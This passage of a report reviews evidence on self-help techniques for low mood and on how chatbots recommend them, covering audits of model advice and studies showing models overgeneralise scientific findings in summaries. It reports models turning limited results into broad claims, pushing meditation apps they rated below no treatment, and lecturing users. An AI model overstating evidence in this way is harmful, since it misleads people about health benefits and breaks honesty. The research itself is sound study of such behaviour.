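Gratitude exercises have much more data behind them. Choi and colleagues found a narrow interval, from 0.15 to 0.22, so the average effect on well-being is almost certainly small and positive. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested six short exercises against three control tasks with 10,696 people in 34 countries. Positive mood was 0.37 higher and life satisfaction 0.12 higher. The effects varied by country, so only positive mood could be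 expected to improve in a country picked at random. The study measured people right after the exercise, so it doesn't show whether the lift in mood lasted.

Some gratitude trials made an unfair comparison because their control groups wrote about daily hassles, which may well make people feel worse. According to *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, an early review of 12 studies found that gratitude exercises had a benefit compared with writing about hassles but none compared with other control tasks.

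In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write a gratitude letter or reflection with a language model that either asked questions or suggested text. Well-being rose in all four groups, which the paper calls "consistent with the activity's intended benefits". But because everyone wrote with AI help, the improvement could have come from the gratitude, the writing or a pleasant few minutes at a computer. The comparison between the two kinds of help is sounder. Suggested text raised positive mood more, while questions made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own.

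### Debriefing, a sensible idea that failed

In the 1980s and 1990s, survivors of accidents and assaults often received psychological debriefing. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* (2016) describes a typical version, in which a counsellor met survivors for a single session within hours or days of the event, explained how trauma affects people, let them share what had happened and prepared them for what might come next. Nobody assessed them first, because exposure to the event seemed reason enough to help. The session was meant to prevent lasting symptoms by getting people to process their emotions quickly.

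Debriefing did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder in randomised trials, although the idea behind it closely resembles the popular case for expressive writing and is just as easy to believe. In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) also found no reduction in depression or anxiety. Six to thirteen months after the event, people who had been debriefed had worse symptoms than the control group, by 0.26 (interval 0.01 to 0.50). They concluded that compulsory debriefing "should cease".

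The evidence that debriefing causes harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that six of the 11 trials in a version of the same review had neutral results and two had negative results, and that the trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to show harm. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023), which looked at trauma at work, found no consistent benefit overall. Four controlled studies showed a significant benefit and one showed a significant harm.

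Most survivors recover without treatment, and *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, from 2026, suggests that debriefing may do harm by interfering with that recovery, because survivors go over the event again so soon. Natural recovery also made debriefing look good in weaker research. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* at first included studies without a proper control group, which showed particularly large effects, but dropped them because nobody could separate the effect of debriefing from that of time passing.

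This shows that a plausible explanation of why a technique should help is poor evidence that it does. It also gives a chatbot a reason not to tell someone who was in a car crash last night to write down everything they remember. It doesn't refute expressive writing, which people usually do in private, over several days and often about events long past.

### The case for recommending weak techniques anyway

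Debriefing needed a counsellor, and employers sometimes made it compulsory. Writing for fifteen minutes needs a pen. There is a serious argument for recommending exercises like that even when the evidence is weak:

1. They cost nothing and can stay private, so they reach people who get no other help.
2. They seldom do harm.
3. A small average can hide large gains for some people.
4. Anyone can try an exercise, keep it if it helps and drop it if it doesn't.
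5. Across millions of users, even a small average benefit relieves a lot of distress.
6. So a chatbot should recommend them freely.

The claim about reach is largely true. Harrer and colleagues cite research in which people who eventually got treatment had typically gone without it for 6 to 8 years if they had a mood disorder, and 9 to 23 years if they had an anxiety disorder. Without a self-help exercise, many of them would get no help this week. Hoult and colleagues add that people caring for a sick relative may have no time for appointments.

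A free technique still takes time, though. People who completed the slow-breathing course spent more than four and a half hours on it and benefited no more than people who breathed at an ordinary pace. Running is also free, so price isn't a reason to prefer writing to exercise, but it is a reason to offer writing to someone who can't or won't exercise.

Four evenings of writing add little to a six-year delay before treatment. But such long delays are also a reason to worry that someone with severe depression will mistake the exercise for treatment, do it for months and put off seeing anyone. No result described here shows how often that happens. A chatbot can easily reduce the risk by mentioning treatment in the same answer.

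The argument about safety holds for the average person but is less reliable for particular people. Even "best possible self" writing, which sounds harmless, seems to suit some people badly. In a study of 63 students that Hoult and colleagues include, those who usually cope by working through their emotions visited the health centre more often after this writing than after a neutral task. In another study, of 40 adults, people prone to catastrophic thoughts about pain had more of them afterwards. Both are small subgroup findings and could be chance, but debriefing also looked harmless until researchers followed people for a year.

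### Hidden gains and personal experience

The idea of hidden gains can be checked with arithmetic. If a share p of people gain an amount g, and the rest change by r on average, then

average effect = p × g + (1 − p) × r

The average effect of expressive writing on depressive symptoms is 0.03. That would be the average if 5% of people gained 0.6, a useful improvement, and everyone else gained nothing. If 20% of people gained 0.6, the other 80% would have to get worse by about 0.11 on average. A small average could therefore mean that a few people have real gains, or that many do while others get worse. Unless someone can tell in advance who will benefit, recommending the exercise to everyone still produces the average effect.

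The weakest step in the argument defenders can make is that people will find out whether the exercise works for them by trying it. With an effect of 0.2, about 26 in 100 people improve a lot, but about 20 of them would have improved anyway. All 26 have reason to think that the exercise worked, and without a control group, none of them can tell whether they would have improved without it.

The other 74 people didn't improve much. If a chatbot told them that the exercise works, they may conclude that they did it badly or that nothing can help them. People who are already depressed may be especially likely to believe this. The trials above don't show how many people blame themselves in this way, so this objection carries less weight than the arithmetic. It also applies mainly to overclaiming, because someone who was told beforehand that most people notice little difference has much less reason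 to blame themselves.

### Small benefits and very many users

Suppose a million people follow a chatbot's advice to try expressive writing, and 20% of them would have improved a lot anyway. With Guo's estimate of 0.12 for depression, anxiety and stress together, about 35,000 more people would improve a lot because of the advice. That is more people than any therapist could help in a lifetime, so it would be odd to call the result trivial.

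But scale multiplies the uncertainty too. For depressive symptoms, the estimate implies about 9,000 extra responders among the same million people, with an interval from 24,000 fewer to 48,000 more. A slightly wrong tip does little damage when a doctor gives it to one patient, but it can do more when a chatbot repeats it to everyone who asks.

The net benefit also depends on what the million people would have done instead. Exercise adds about 15 responders per 100 people, by the estimate from the soundest trials. If 230,000 of the million wrote when they would otherwise have exercised, the lost benefit would cancel all 35,000 extra responders. With the lower estimate for writing, it would take only about 60,000 people. These break-even points are rough, because the exercise figure comes from people with depression who had joined a trial, and many people who intend to take up running never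 do. Still, they are a reason for a chatbot to be more careful about which technique it recommends first than about which ones it mentions.

Schools have tried something like this on a large scale by teaching mindfulness to every pupil, whether or not they had a problem. *Adolescents do not benefit from universal school-based mindfulness interventions* (2024) reanalysed the trials. Pupils who had the lessons were no better off in depression, anxiety or well-being than pupils who got nothing. They did have slightly less anxiety and stress (0.17) and slightly higher well-being (0.10) than pupils who did another activity. Stricter comparisons like this one usually show smaller benefits, not larger ones, so these small benefits may not be real. Teenagers in a classroom differ from adults who ask a chatbot for help, but the result is a reason not to assume that a whole population would benefit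 as much, on average, as willing participants do.

### Mentioning a technique and saying that it works

The low-cost argument does justify something. It is worth suggesting an exercise if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that it helps this person, B is how much it would help, and C is everything it costs, including time, side effects and better things it displaces. When C is very small, p can be small too. If there is a one in ten chance that writing will give someone real relief, an hour spread over a week may be a good bet for a person who likes to write.

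Saying that the exercise works is different from suggesting that someone try it. The claim that it works is justified only if p is high, regardless of C. Being easy to try is a reason to try an exercise, but it isn't evidence that the exercise works. The argument for recommending easy exercises goes wrong by lowering the standard for both statements, so that "you could try this" turns into "this will help".

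Cochrane keeps the two apart in its summary for the public. In the usual wording for low and moderate certainty, exercise "may be moderately effective" compared with no therapy, and there is "probably" little or no difference between exercise and psychological therapy. Applied to someone with low mood, similar standards might look like this:

| What the chatbot does | What the evidence should show | Techniques that qualify |
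|---|---|---|
| Mentions the technique as an option | A plausible benefit and little sign of harm in similar people | Expressive writing, gratitude exercises, breathing exercises |
| Says that it may help | An average benefit in randomised trials that is large enough to matter, even if certainty is low | Exercise and, with more doubt, behavioural activation, digital programmes and mindfulness apps |
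| Says that it helps | At least moderate certainty of a benefit large enough to matter, in similar people | None of those compared here |
| Advises against it | No benefit in trials, and some sign of harm | Single-session debriefing after a trauma |

Gratitude exercises come closest to the third row, but for a narrower claim. A chatbot could fairly say that they tend to improve well-being slightly, as long as it doesn't present this improvement as relief from depression.

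For the person with the breakup, an answer that keeps to these standards could be short:

> Regular exercise may lift your mood, and it has some of the best evidence of anything you can start on your own. Planning to do a few things this coming week that you used to enjoy may also help. If you like writing, you could try that for a few evenings, but it probably won't change your mood much. If you've felt this low on most days for two weeks or more, it's a good idea to talk to a doctor or therapist now, and you can do any of these as well.

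## What language models recommend and whether people follow it

Measuring what chatbots recommend requires an audit, a study that sends many standard questions to AI models and systematically codes the answers. The largest so far is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), from a team based at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team put mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 answers. The audit describes in detail the therapies, drugs and apps that models recommend, but it leaves out self-help exercises such as expressive writing.

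### How the audit worked

Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 short case descriptions. Seventeen describe a condition such as major depression, panic disorder or anorexia. The other two describe people who probably need little or no treatment: someone whose spouse died three weeks ago, and someone who is stressed by a new job but already settling in. Each case comes in three versions, told by a clinician about a patient, by a relative, or by the person concerned. In the depression case, the clinician's version reads like a medical chart, while the person's own version begins "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now".

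Each prompt paired a description with one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for me?"), and the others asked whether the model would recommend any medication, any therapy, any procedure such as brain stimulation, or any app. Every model received each of the 285 prompts three times.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the 41 audited models, then listed the treatments and resources named in each answer and noted whether the answer recommended each one, mentioned it neutrally, advised against it or gave mixed advice. Team members coded 200 answers by hand as a check. The model agreed with them on whether an answer advised against a treatment about as well as they agreed with each other (0.83 versus 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

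The audit counts a treatment as recommended unless the answer steered the person away from it, because someone who asks for options may take a bare mention as advice. This rule hardly changes the totals, since models endorsed 85% of the treatments they named and mentioned only 4% neutrally. But it means the recommendation rates don't distinguish "you could try this", which is fair advice for a weak technique, from "this will help", which overclaims.

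In a second part of the audit, 29 of the models rated 139 medications, 69 therapies, 34 procedures and 101 digital tools for each case. They rated each option from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (one of the first to consider). Every list also included the option of no treatment of that kind.

All of this took place between 21 and 24 August 2026. The audited models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models by early December. The researchers queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the hidden instructions, memory and web search that consumer chatbots often add, so people using an app may get different answers.

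### Near-universal choices

For several conditions, almost every answer named the same therapy.

| Case | Therapy recommended most often | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline personality disorder | Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling intense emotions | 98.5% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | Cognitive behavioural therapy | 92.5% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, in which patients recall the trauma while making guided eye movements | 92.4% |
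| Social anxiety disorder | Cognitive behavioural therapy | 92.1% |
| Chronic insomnia | Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia | 91.7% |

These shares combine answers to the open question and the question about therapy. All 41 models recommended each of the five. Across the 17 conditions, the most common therapy appeared in a median of 84% of answers. Models agreed less about other kinds of treatment. The median was 60% for the most common medication, 44% for the most common digital tool, and 25% for the most common procedure.

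These are established treatments, so the agreement is mostly reassuring. It also means that asking a second chatbot adds less than a second opinion usually does. If the models have all learned the same mistake from similar training data, a person could ask five of them and get the same wrong answer.

Answers to the open question recommended an average of 11.8 things, counting helplines, books and medical tests. The audit recorded whether each option appeared, but not where in the answer. Proportionate advice depends on both the contents and their order, and the order may matter more, because someone with depression and no energy won't do twelve things.

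### Cases that need little treatment

Models recommended less in the two milder cases. In answers to the open question, they recommended an average of 1.6 things for the person with the new job and 5.0 for the bereaved person. When they rated the options for the new job case, they ranked "no treatment" first or tied for first 93% of the time. For the bereaved person, 54% of answers recommended supportive therapy, which models rated +2.8 on average, compared with +1.8 for no therapy.

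Apps were the exception, as Flathers and colleagues found that models recommended Headspace and Calm, two popular meditation apps, in all 19 cases, and that one of the two was the most common digital recommendation in 7 of them. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace for the stressed person in 84% of answers and Calm for the bereaved person in 84%. When asked the open question, they did so in 6.5% and 1.1% of answers. Models could have answered the question about apps with "no", and for the stressed person they had rated using no digital tool (above 2.6) higher than Headspace (2.2).

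Recommending a meditation app is defensible, since mindfulness apps reduced depressive symptoms by an average of 0.24 in trials and many people find them pleasant. But that average doesn't justify recommending the same two apps for everything from nerves about a new job to a first episode of schizophrenia. Both apps are widely downloaded and heavily funded, and the audit can't show whether marketing has influenced the models or whether the apps' names just appear very often in training data.

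The same could easily happen with writing exercises. "Would journaling help me?" is a narrow question, like the one that raised Headspace from 6.5% of answers to 84%. Someone who asks it may well get a more favorable answer about journaling than someone who asks what to do about low mood, although the audit didn't test this.

### Backup treatments and their conditions

Flathers and colleagues tested whether models recommend the options they rate highly. They ranked the options for each case by how often answers recommended them, and again by their average rating. The rank correlation, which measures how well the two rankings match, was positive for all 76 combinations of case and list, with a median of .57. Most options rarely appeared in answers, so their order by recommendation rate is close to arbitrary, which probably lowers the correlation. Of the 621 options that appeared in at least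 5% of answers, 537 had an average rating above zero.

The mismatches came mainly from narrow questions. When models were asked about one kind of treatment, 136 of the 777 options they commonly recommended had average ratings below zero, and more than half of those 136 were procedures. For the open question, 8 of the 239 commonly recommended options had average ratings below zero.

Many of the low ratings arose because the models were asked how suitable each option would be as a first choice. A drug can be a poor first choice and still be worth trying if the first one fails. The researchers therefore searched the text around each mention of four such treatments for language that limited its use.

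| Treatment and case | Average rating as a first choice | Answers that mention it | Answers that limit its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone, for obsessive-compulsive disorder | −0.3 and −0.4 | 293 | 291 |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence), for generalised anxiety | −0.3 to −0.6 | 541 | 539 |
| Deep brain stimulation (surgically implanted electrodes), for obsessive-compulsive disorder | −1.8 | 408 | 382 |
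| Complicated grief therapy, for ordinary grief after three weeks | −0.03 | 246 | 211 |

Typical limits were that a doctor might add an antipsychotic if the usual drug had only partly worked, or that grief therapy would make sense if the grief persisted. The 539 could be somewhat too high because the search was broad. For benzodiazepines it accepted the word "cognitive", presumably to catch warnings about memory and concentration, but this also matches "cognitive behavioural therapy" on a neighbouring line.

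Even so, models clearly can attach conditions to a recommendation, as a careful answer about expressive writing should. But they may not do so for a self-help exercise. The risk of dependence on benzodiazepines is well known, and articles about the drugs routinely mention it. The evidence that expressive writing may set back people who brood about a separation comes from one trial with 90 participants, and most popular articles about journaling don't mention it.

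### Different askers get different answers

The advice also depended on who was asking. Seeing a professional was recommended in 95% of answers to relatives and to people describing themselves, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Even for the person settling into a new job, 53% of answers to the open question mentioned professional help, although many of these may have suggested it only if the stress continued. Only 11% of all answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor, but the rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in less than 2%.

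How often models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder, depended on both who was asking and what they asked. When the question was open, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to people describing their own binges. When the question was about medication, the shares were 91%, 83% and 79%. So models usually told patients about the drug if asked about medication, but seldom brought it up otherwise.

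The difference can't be attributed entirely to who was asking, because the versions also differed in how often they named the diagnosis. The clinician's version named it in all 17 conditions, the relative's in six and the person's own in seven. When only symptoms are given, more caution about a stimulant is reasonable, because the same drug can be risky for someone with bulimia or anorexia.

Clinicians also got more detail. Of 211 answers to clinicians that mentioned the two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 80 gave a dose, compared with 4 of 82 such answers to everyone else. Leaving out the dose protects people who can't prescribe the drug anyway, but leaving out the details of an exercise leaves people worse off, because "try journaling" without a topic, a time limit or an end date is no longer the procedure that researchers tested.

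### What models cite as evidence

Flathers and colleagues also searched the answers for names of authorities and for phrases that present a treatment as well supported. These are the results for the 7,011 answers to the question about therapy.

| Word or name in the answer | Share of therapy answers |
|---|---|
| "Evidence-based" | 47% |
| "First-line" | 33% |
| "Gold standard" | 26% |
| "Guideline" | 9% |
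| FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration | 6% |
| NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England | 4% |
| "APA", the initials of the American Psychiatric and Psychological Associations | 4% |
| Clinical or randomised trials, or peer review | 3% |
| Meta-analysis | 2% |
| Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews | 0.2% |

Almost half of the therapy answers used the phrase "evidence-based", and about one in 500 mentioned Cochrane. For drugs and devices, models could cite a regulator. They mentioned the FDA in 30% of answers about medication and 45% of answers about procedures, and the next word was usually "approved" or "cleared". No regulator approves talking therapies or writing exercises in this way, and models seem to use "evidence-based" instead.

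People describing their own problems got the fewest sources to check. Across all five questions, 28% of the answers they received contained "evidence-based" and 3% contained "guideline", a ratio of about ten to one. For clinicians, the figures were 52% and 17%, or about three to one.

The label "evidence-based" may well be correct for a treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, and the search counted words without checking whether they were accurate. But the label has several meanings, and someone who reads it in a chatbot's answer can't tell which one applies or how large the benefit is. If models use it as freely for expressive writing, the technique will sound as well supported as the treatments in the first table.

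### Consistency is not accuracy

Experts often disagree about which treatment suits a case, so Flathers and colleagues' audit described what models recommend without marking it right or wrong. The correlation of .57 therefore measures how consistent the models' recommendations are with the models' own ratings.

Suppose a model has learned from thousands of magazine articles that journaling relieves depression. It will recommend journaling often and rate it at +3, so its advice will match its rating. Only a comparison with trials, where the average effect of expressive writing on depressive symptoms is 0.03, would reveal the mistake.

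Results for individual models show that consistency is a poor measure of the quality of advice. Only 4% of the recommendations from Qwen3-8B, a small model, were options it had rated below zero, but 15% were options the other models rated below zero. Claude Opus 5 was the least consistent of the 29 models, with 14% of its recommendations being options it had rated below zero, because it recommended a wide range of options and gave fairly low ratings. A model that mentions backup treatments and rates them as poor first choices will look inconsistent on this measure, although its advice may be good.

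### The exercises that nobody counted

The bigger gap for self-help is that the model that extracted treatments for the audit was instructed to leave out any coping technique or exercise that an answer itself taught. The guide for the human coders gave breathing exercises and journaling as examples of what not to list. Named apps, books and workbooks did count, so an answer that just said "try Headspace" would have added one to the totals, while an answer that explained a four-day course of expressive writing in full would have added nothing.

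The researchers also drafted a question about "self-directed change" (what people could do on their own) but did not run it. The list of 69 therapies for models to rate includes written exposure therapy but not expressive writing, so the audit also lacks a rating for expressive writing.

The choice is reasonable in a study of treatments that people can seek outside the conversation, but it leaves unknown how many of the answers mentioned journaling. The counts for the milder cases may also understate how much the answers suggested. The average of 1.6 recommendations for the stressed person excludes any walking, breathing or writing, so some of those answers could have included long lists of exercises. Flathers and colleagues plan to release all 35,055 answers, and searching them for "journal" would be a quick way to estimate how often journaling was mentioned.

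### Replies to everyday distress

Many people who could use a self-help exercise never ask for a treatment and just say that they feel awful. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) studied how models reply to such messages. They used AI models to write 54 messages about mild to moderate everyday difficulties, in styles ranging from raw venting to practical requests, and sent each to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinical coders sorted the contents of the 162 replies into eight categories.

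About 90% of the replies acknowledged the feeling or told the person that it made sense. About 85% offered an emotion-focused suggestion, even though some people may only have wanted to vent, and 67% offered an interpretation of what the person was going through. The 85% covers every kind of emotion-focused suggestion, so it shows only how often a writing exercise could come up. Notsu and colleagues also found that the replies resembled techniques therapists use to build emotional awareness, but sounded more like a lesson than a therapist would. Some models told people what they were feeling instead of asking them.

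An earlier study, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied to the same two scripted conversations, one about a relationship problem and one about depression and social anxiety that leads to suicidal thoughts. Two raters then coded each reply by its purpose.

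On average, chatbots made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 for therapists, and offered reassurance 1.6 times, compared with 0.2. Their replies were also 3.6 times as long (about 1,415 words compared with 393), so some of the extra suggestions may just reflect the extra text. Length can't explain why chatbots asked for more detail only about half as often as therapists did (3.4 times compared with 6.6).

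Scholich and colleagues collected the chatbots' replies in May 2024 from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only two conversations, so the exact numbers mean little. The scripts were also fixed, so any questions asked in reply went unanswered. Still, much newer models had a lecturing tone two years later, which suggests that the habit persists. This habit matters for expressive writing because several conditions for recommending it depend on facts that a person may not volunteer, such as flashbacks or constant brooding. A chatbot that suggests the exercise before asking about them can easily recommend it to someone it doesn't suit.

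People seem to like chatbots' answers to mental health questions. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) paired therapists' answers to 90 questions from a counselling website with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, were not told that some answers came from AI. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive, and neither was good at telling them from the therapists' answers. Even so, 74% of participants said they would rather turn to a human therapist if they needed help.

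Members of the public rated whether an answer was clear, encouraging and respectful, whether it addressed the question, and whether they liked it. They did not rate whether it described a technique's benefits correctly, which most people could not judge. A warm, fluent paragraph promising that writing will help the reader heal could score very well on all the scales they used.

### Whether people follow the advice

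How well chatbots' suggestions match the evidence matters mainly if people follow them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether they do, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. That model dates from May 2024, so it is older than any of the models whose replies Notsu and colleagues coded.

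Most participants discussed a personal matter of their choice involving health, work or relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how much the instructions stressed safety, how concrete the advice was meant to be, and whether the model knew personal details about the participant. A ninth group, the control group, talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice and how they were feeling.

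Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the instructions about safety and concreteness made no clear difference. People followed health advice somewhat more often than work advice (73% versus 65%).

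They were also willing to follow advice about serious matters. Of the people whose problem was very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest share of any group. People were about as likely to follow advice that had larger consequences, was harder to reverse or took longer to carry out as they were to follow trivial advice. Chatbot users therefore can't be relied on to discount a suggestion because a lot depends on it.

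These are self-reports, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. That could inflate the figures in both groups, but it doesn't easily explain the 16-percentage-point gap between them. The trial also tested a 20-minute conversation, which may be more persuasive than one line in a list of tips.

### No lasting gain in well-being

Following the advice did not leave people better off than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and general well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies, relative to their starting scores (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). One unit on such a score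 is usually about one standard deviation, so even the immediate difference was very small.

The pattern looks a lot like the results of expressive writing trials, where mood dipped straight after writing and there was little or no difference weeks later.

The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial shows that advice on a personal problem had no more lasting benefit than a friendly chat about hobbies. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Average well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had much lasting effect, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. The participants were also a cross-section of the public. People with depression have more room to improve, and they might have benefited more or been harmed.

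Some participants also got worse, which averages could hide. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, roughly 6% to 8% moved into the range that suggests a disorder or worsened by a meaningful amount, and the rates were similar whether they had talked about a problem or a hobby. A safety filter checked every chatbot message before participants saw it, and the researchers later judged that only 0.09% of the messages had contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The filter checked only for harm, so it would presumably have passed a suggestion to write in a journal every night, whether or not that was likely to work.

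People who followed the advice did report more improvement than people who didn't, and they were more likely to say that it had made them feel better. The differences were about as large for advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were already ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. Either way, this is one more reason not to rely on users' reports that an exercise worked.

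The trial did not record how many people received or tried a writing exercise. But if people followed such a suggestion at the same rate, a chatbot would need to suggest writing to only about 1.3 million people for a million of them to try it.

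## How chatbots overstate evidence, and why

A chatbot can be right to recommend expressive writing and still overstate its benefit. One way to test for this is to give a model the text of a study and ask for a summary. If the summary overstates the result, the reason can't be that the model lacked the facts.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading medical and science journals, in many cases several times and with different instructions. Two researchers then judged whether the conclusions in each text stayed within the study's results or went beyond them in any of three ways. Applied to an imaginary writing trial, the three look like this:

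| What changes | Restricted wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| The number or group disappears | "Some of the students felt less anxious after writing" | "Writing makes students less anxious" |
| The past becomes the present | "Writing reduced anxiety in this trial" | "Writing reduces anxiety" |
| A finding becomes advice | "The writers were less anxious a month later" | "Anxious people should try writing" |

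Each change is easy to miss. For example, one study concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

The results for the 100 medical abstracts show how much the models differed.

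| Source of the text | Share with a broad conclusion, simple request | Share when told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

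Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation by subtracting the share of abstracts with broad conclusions (20%) from the share of each model's summaries with broad conclusions. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the difference was between 26 and 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions. This understates the problem, because 20 of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion and only 80 could become broader. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those 80 when told to avoid inaccuracies.

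The Claude models did best. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but that doesn't mean they were faithful. The share of broad conclusions rose from 20% in the abstracts to 40% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5's share was 41%, which just passed it (p = 0.047).

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.90 times as high when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. They tried only one such instruction, so a different request for accuracy might work better.

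Medical experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, so their summaries could be compared with the models'. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high (3.06 to 7.70) in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is easy to misunderstand, because odds are not the same as probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, a little under twice the share. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might well have done no better than the models.

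The study judged summaries by how faithful they were to the original text, so it can't show how many of the broader claims were false, since some findings do justify a general statement. It also tested no model newer than March 2025, and it asked models to summarise rather than give advice. A chatbot that answers a question about low mood from memory has no abstract to follow, so its claims could be even broader.

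Many of the broadened claims kept a cautious word such as "may" or "suggests", but this only partly corrects the overstatement. "Expressive writing may reduce anxiety" is less certain than "expressive writing reduces anxiety", but it still doesn't specify how much or for whom. A reader could take it to mean that writing has some chance of helping a lot, when the average benefit in trials is small at best.

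### How readers take a sentence like "writing reduces anxiety"

Linguists call "writing reduces anxiety" a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". In the abstracts, the most common way of broadening a claim was to turn one with a number or limit into a generic. "Children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children, and it remains true if one child hates them. Similarly, someone could defend "writing reduces anxiety" by saying that it helps a few people slightly, while a reader could take it to mean that writing will certainly help them.

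Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how 192 laypeople and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, read such sentences. Everyone rated 18 real findings on five-point scales, including ones for how widely each finding applied and how credible it was. A finding appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests").

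Participants judged that generics applied more widely than past-tense versions, by 0.36 points, and hedged ones, by 0.30. They did not find generics more credible than past-tense versions, which scored 0.05 points higher. Psychologists read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, but they mean that a researcher can write "writing reduces anxiety", intending "on average, in our sample", and have readers who take the claim more broadly.

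Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models rated generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 rated them more than a point more credible. The last question was how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Only 6% of the people chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% preferred "This study suggests that…". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message".

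Models don't necessarily write generics because they read them broadly. DeepSeek read generics more broadly than ChatGPT-5 did, but still chose "This study suggests" in 56% of its responses. Choosing cautious wording from a list doesn't guarantee careful writing, however, as an earlier version of DeepSeek was among the worst at summarising abstracts.

The past tense may not be enough to prevent the misreading. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that generic health headlines seemed slightly more generalisable than headlines with "some", but no more so than past-tense headlines. The two studies may disagree because one included experts, and psychologists' ratings fell further than laypeople's when a finding was put in the past tense. So for an ordinary reader, "writing helped some people a little" is probably safer than "writing reduced anxiety".

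### Confident answers to leading questions

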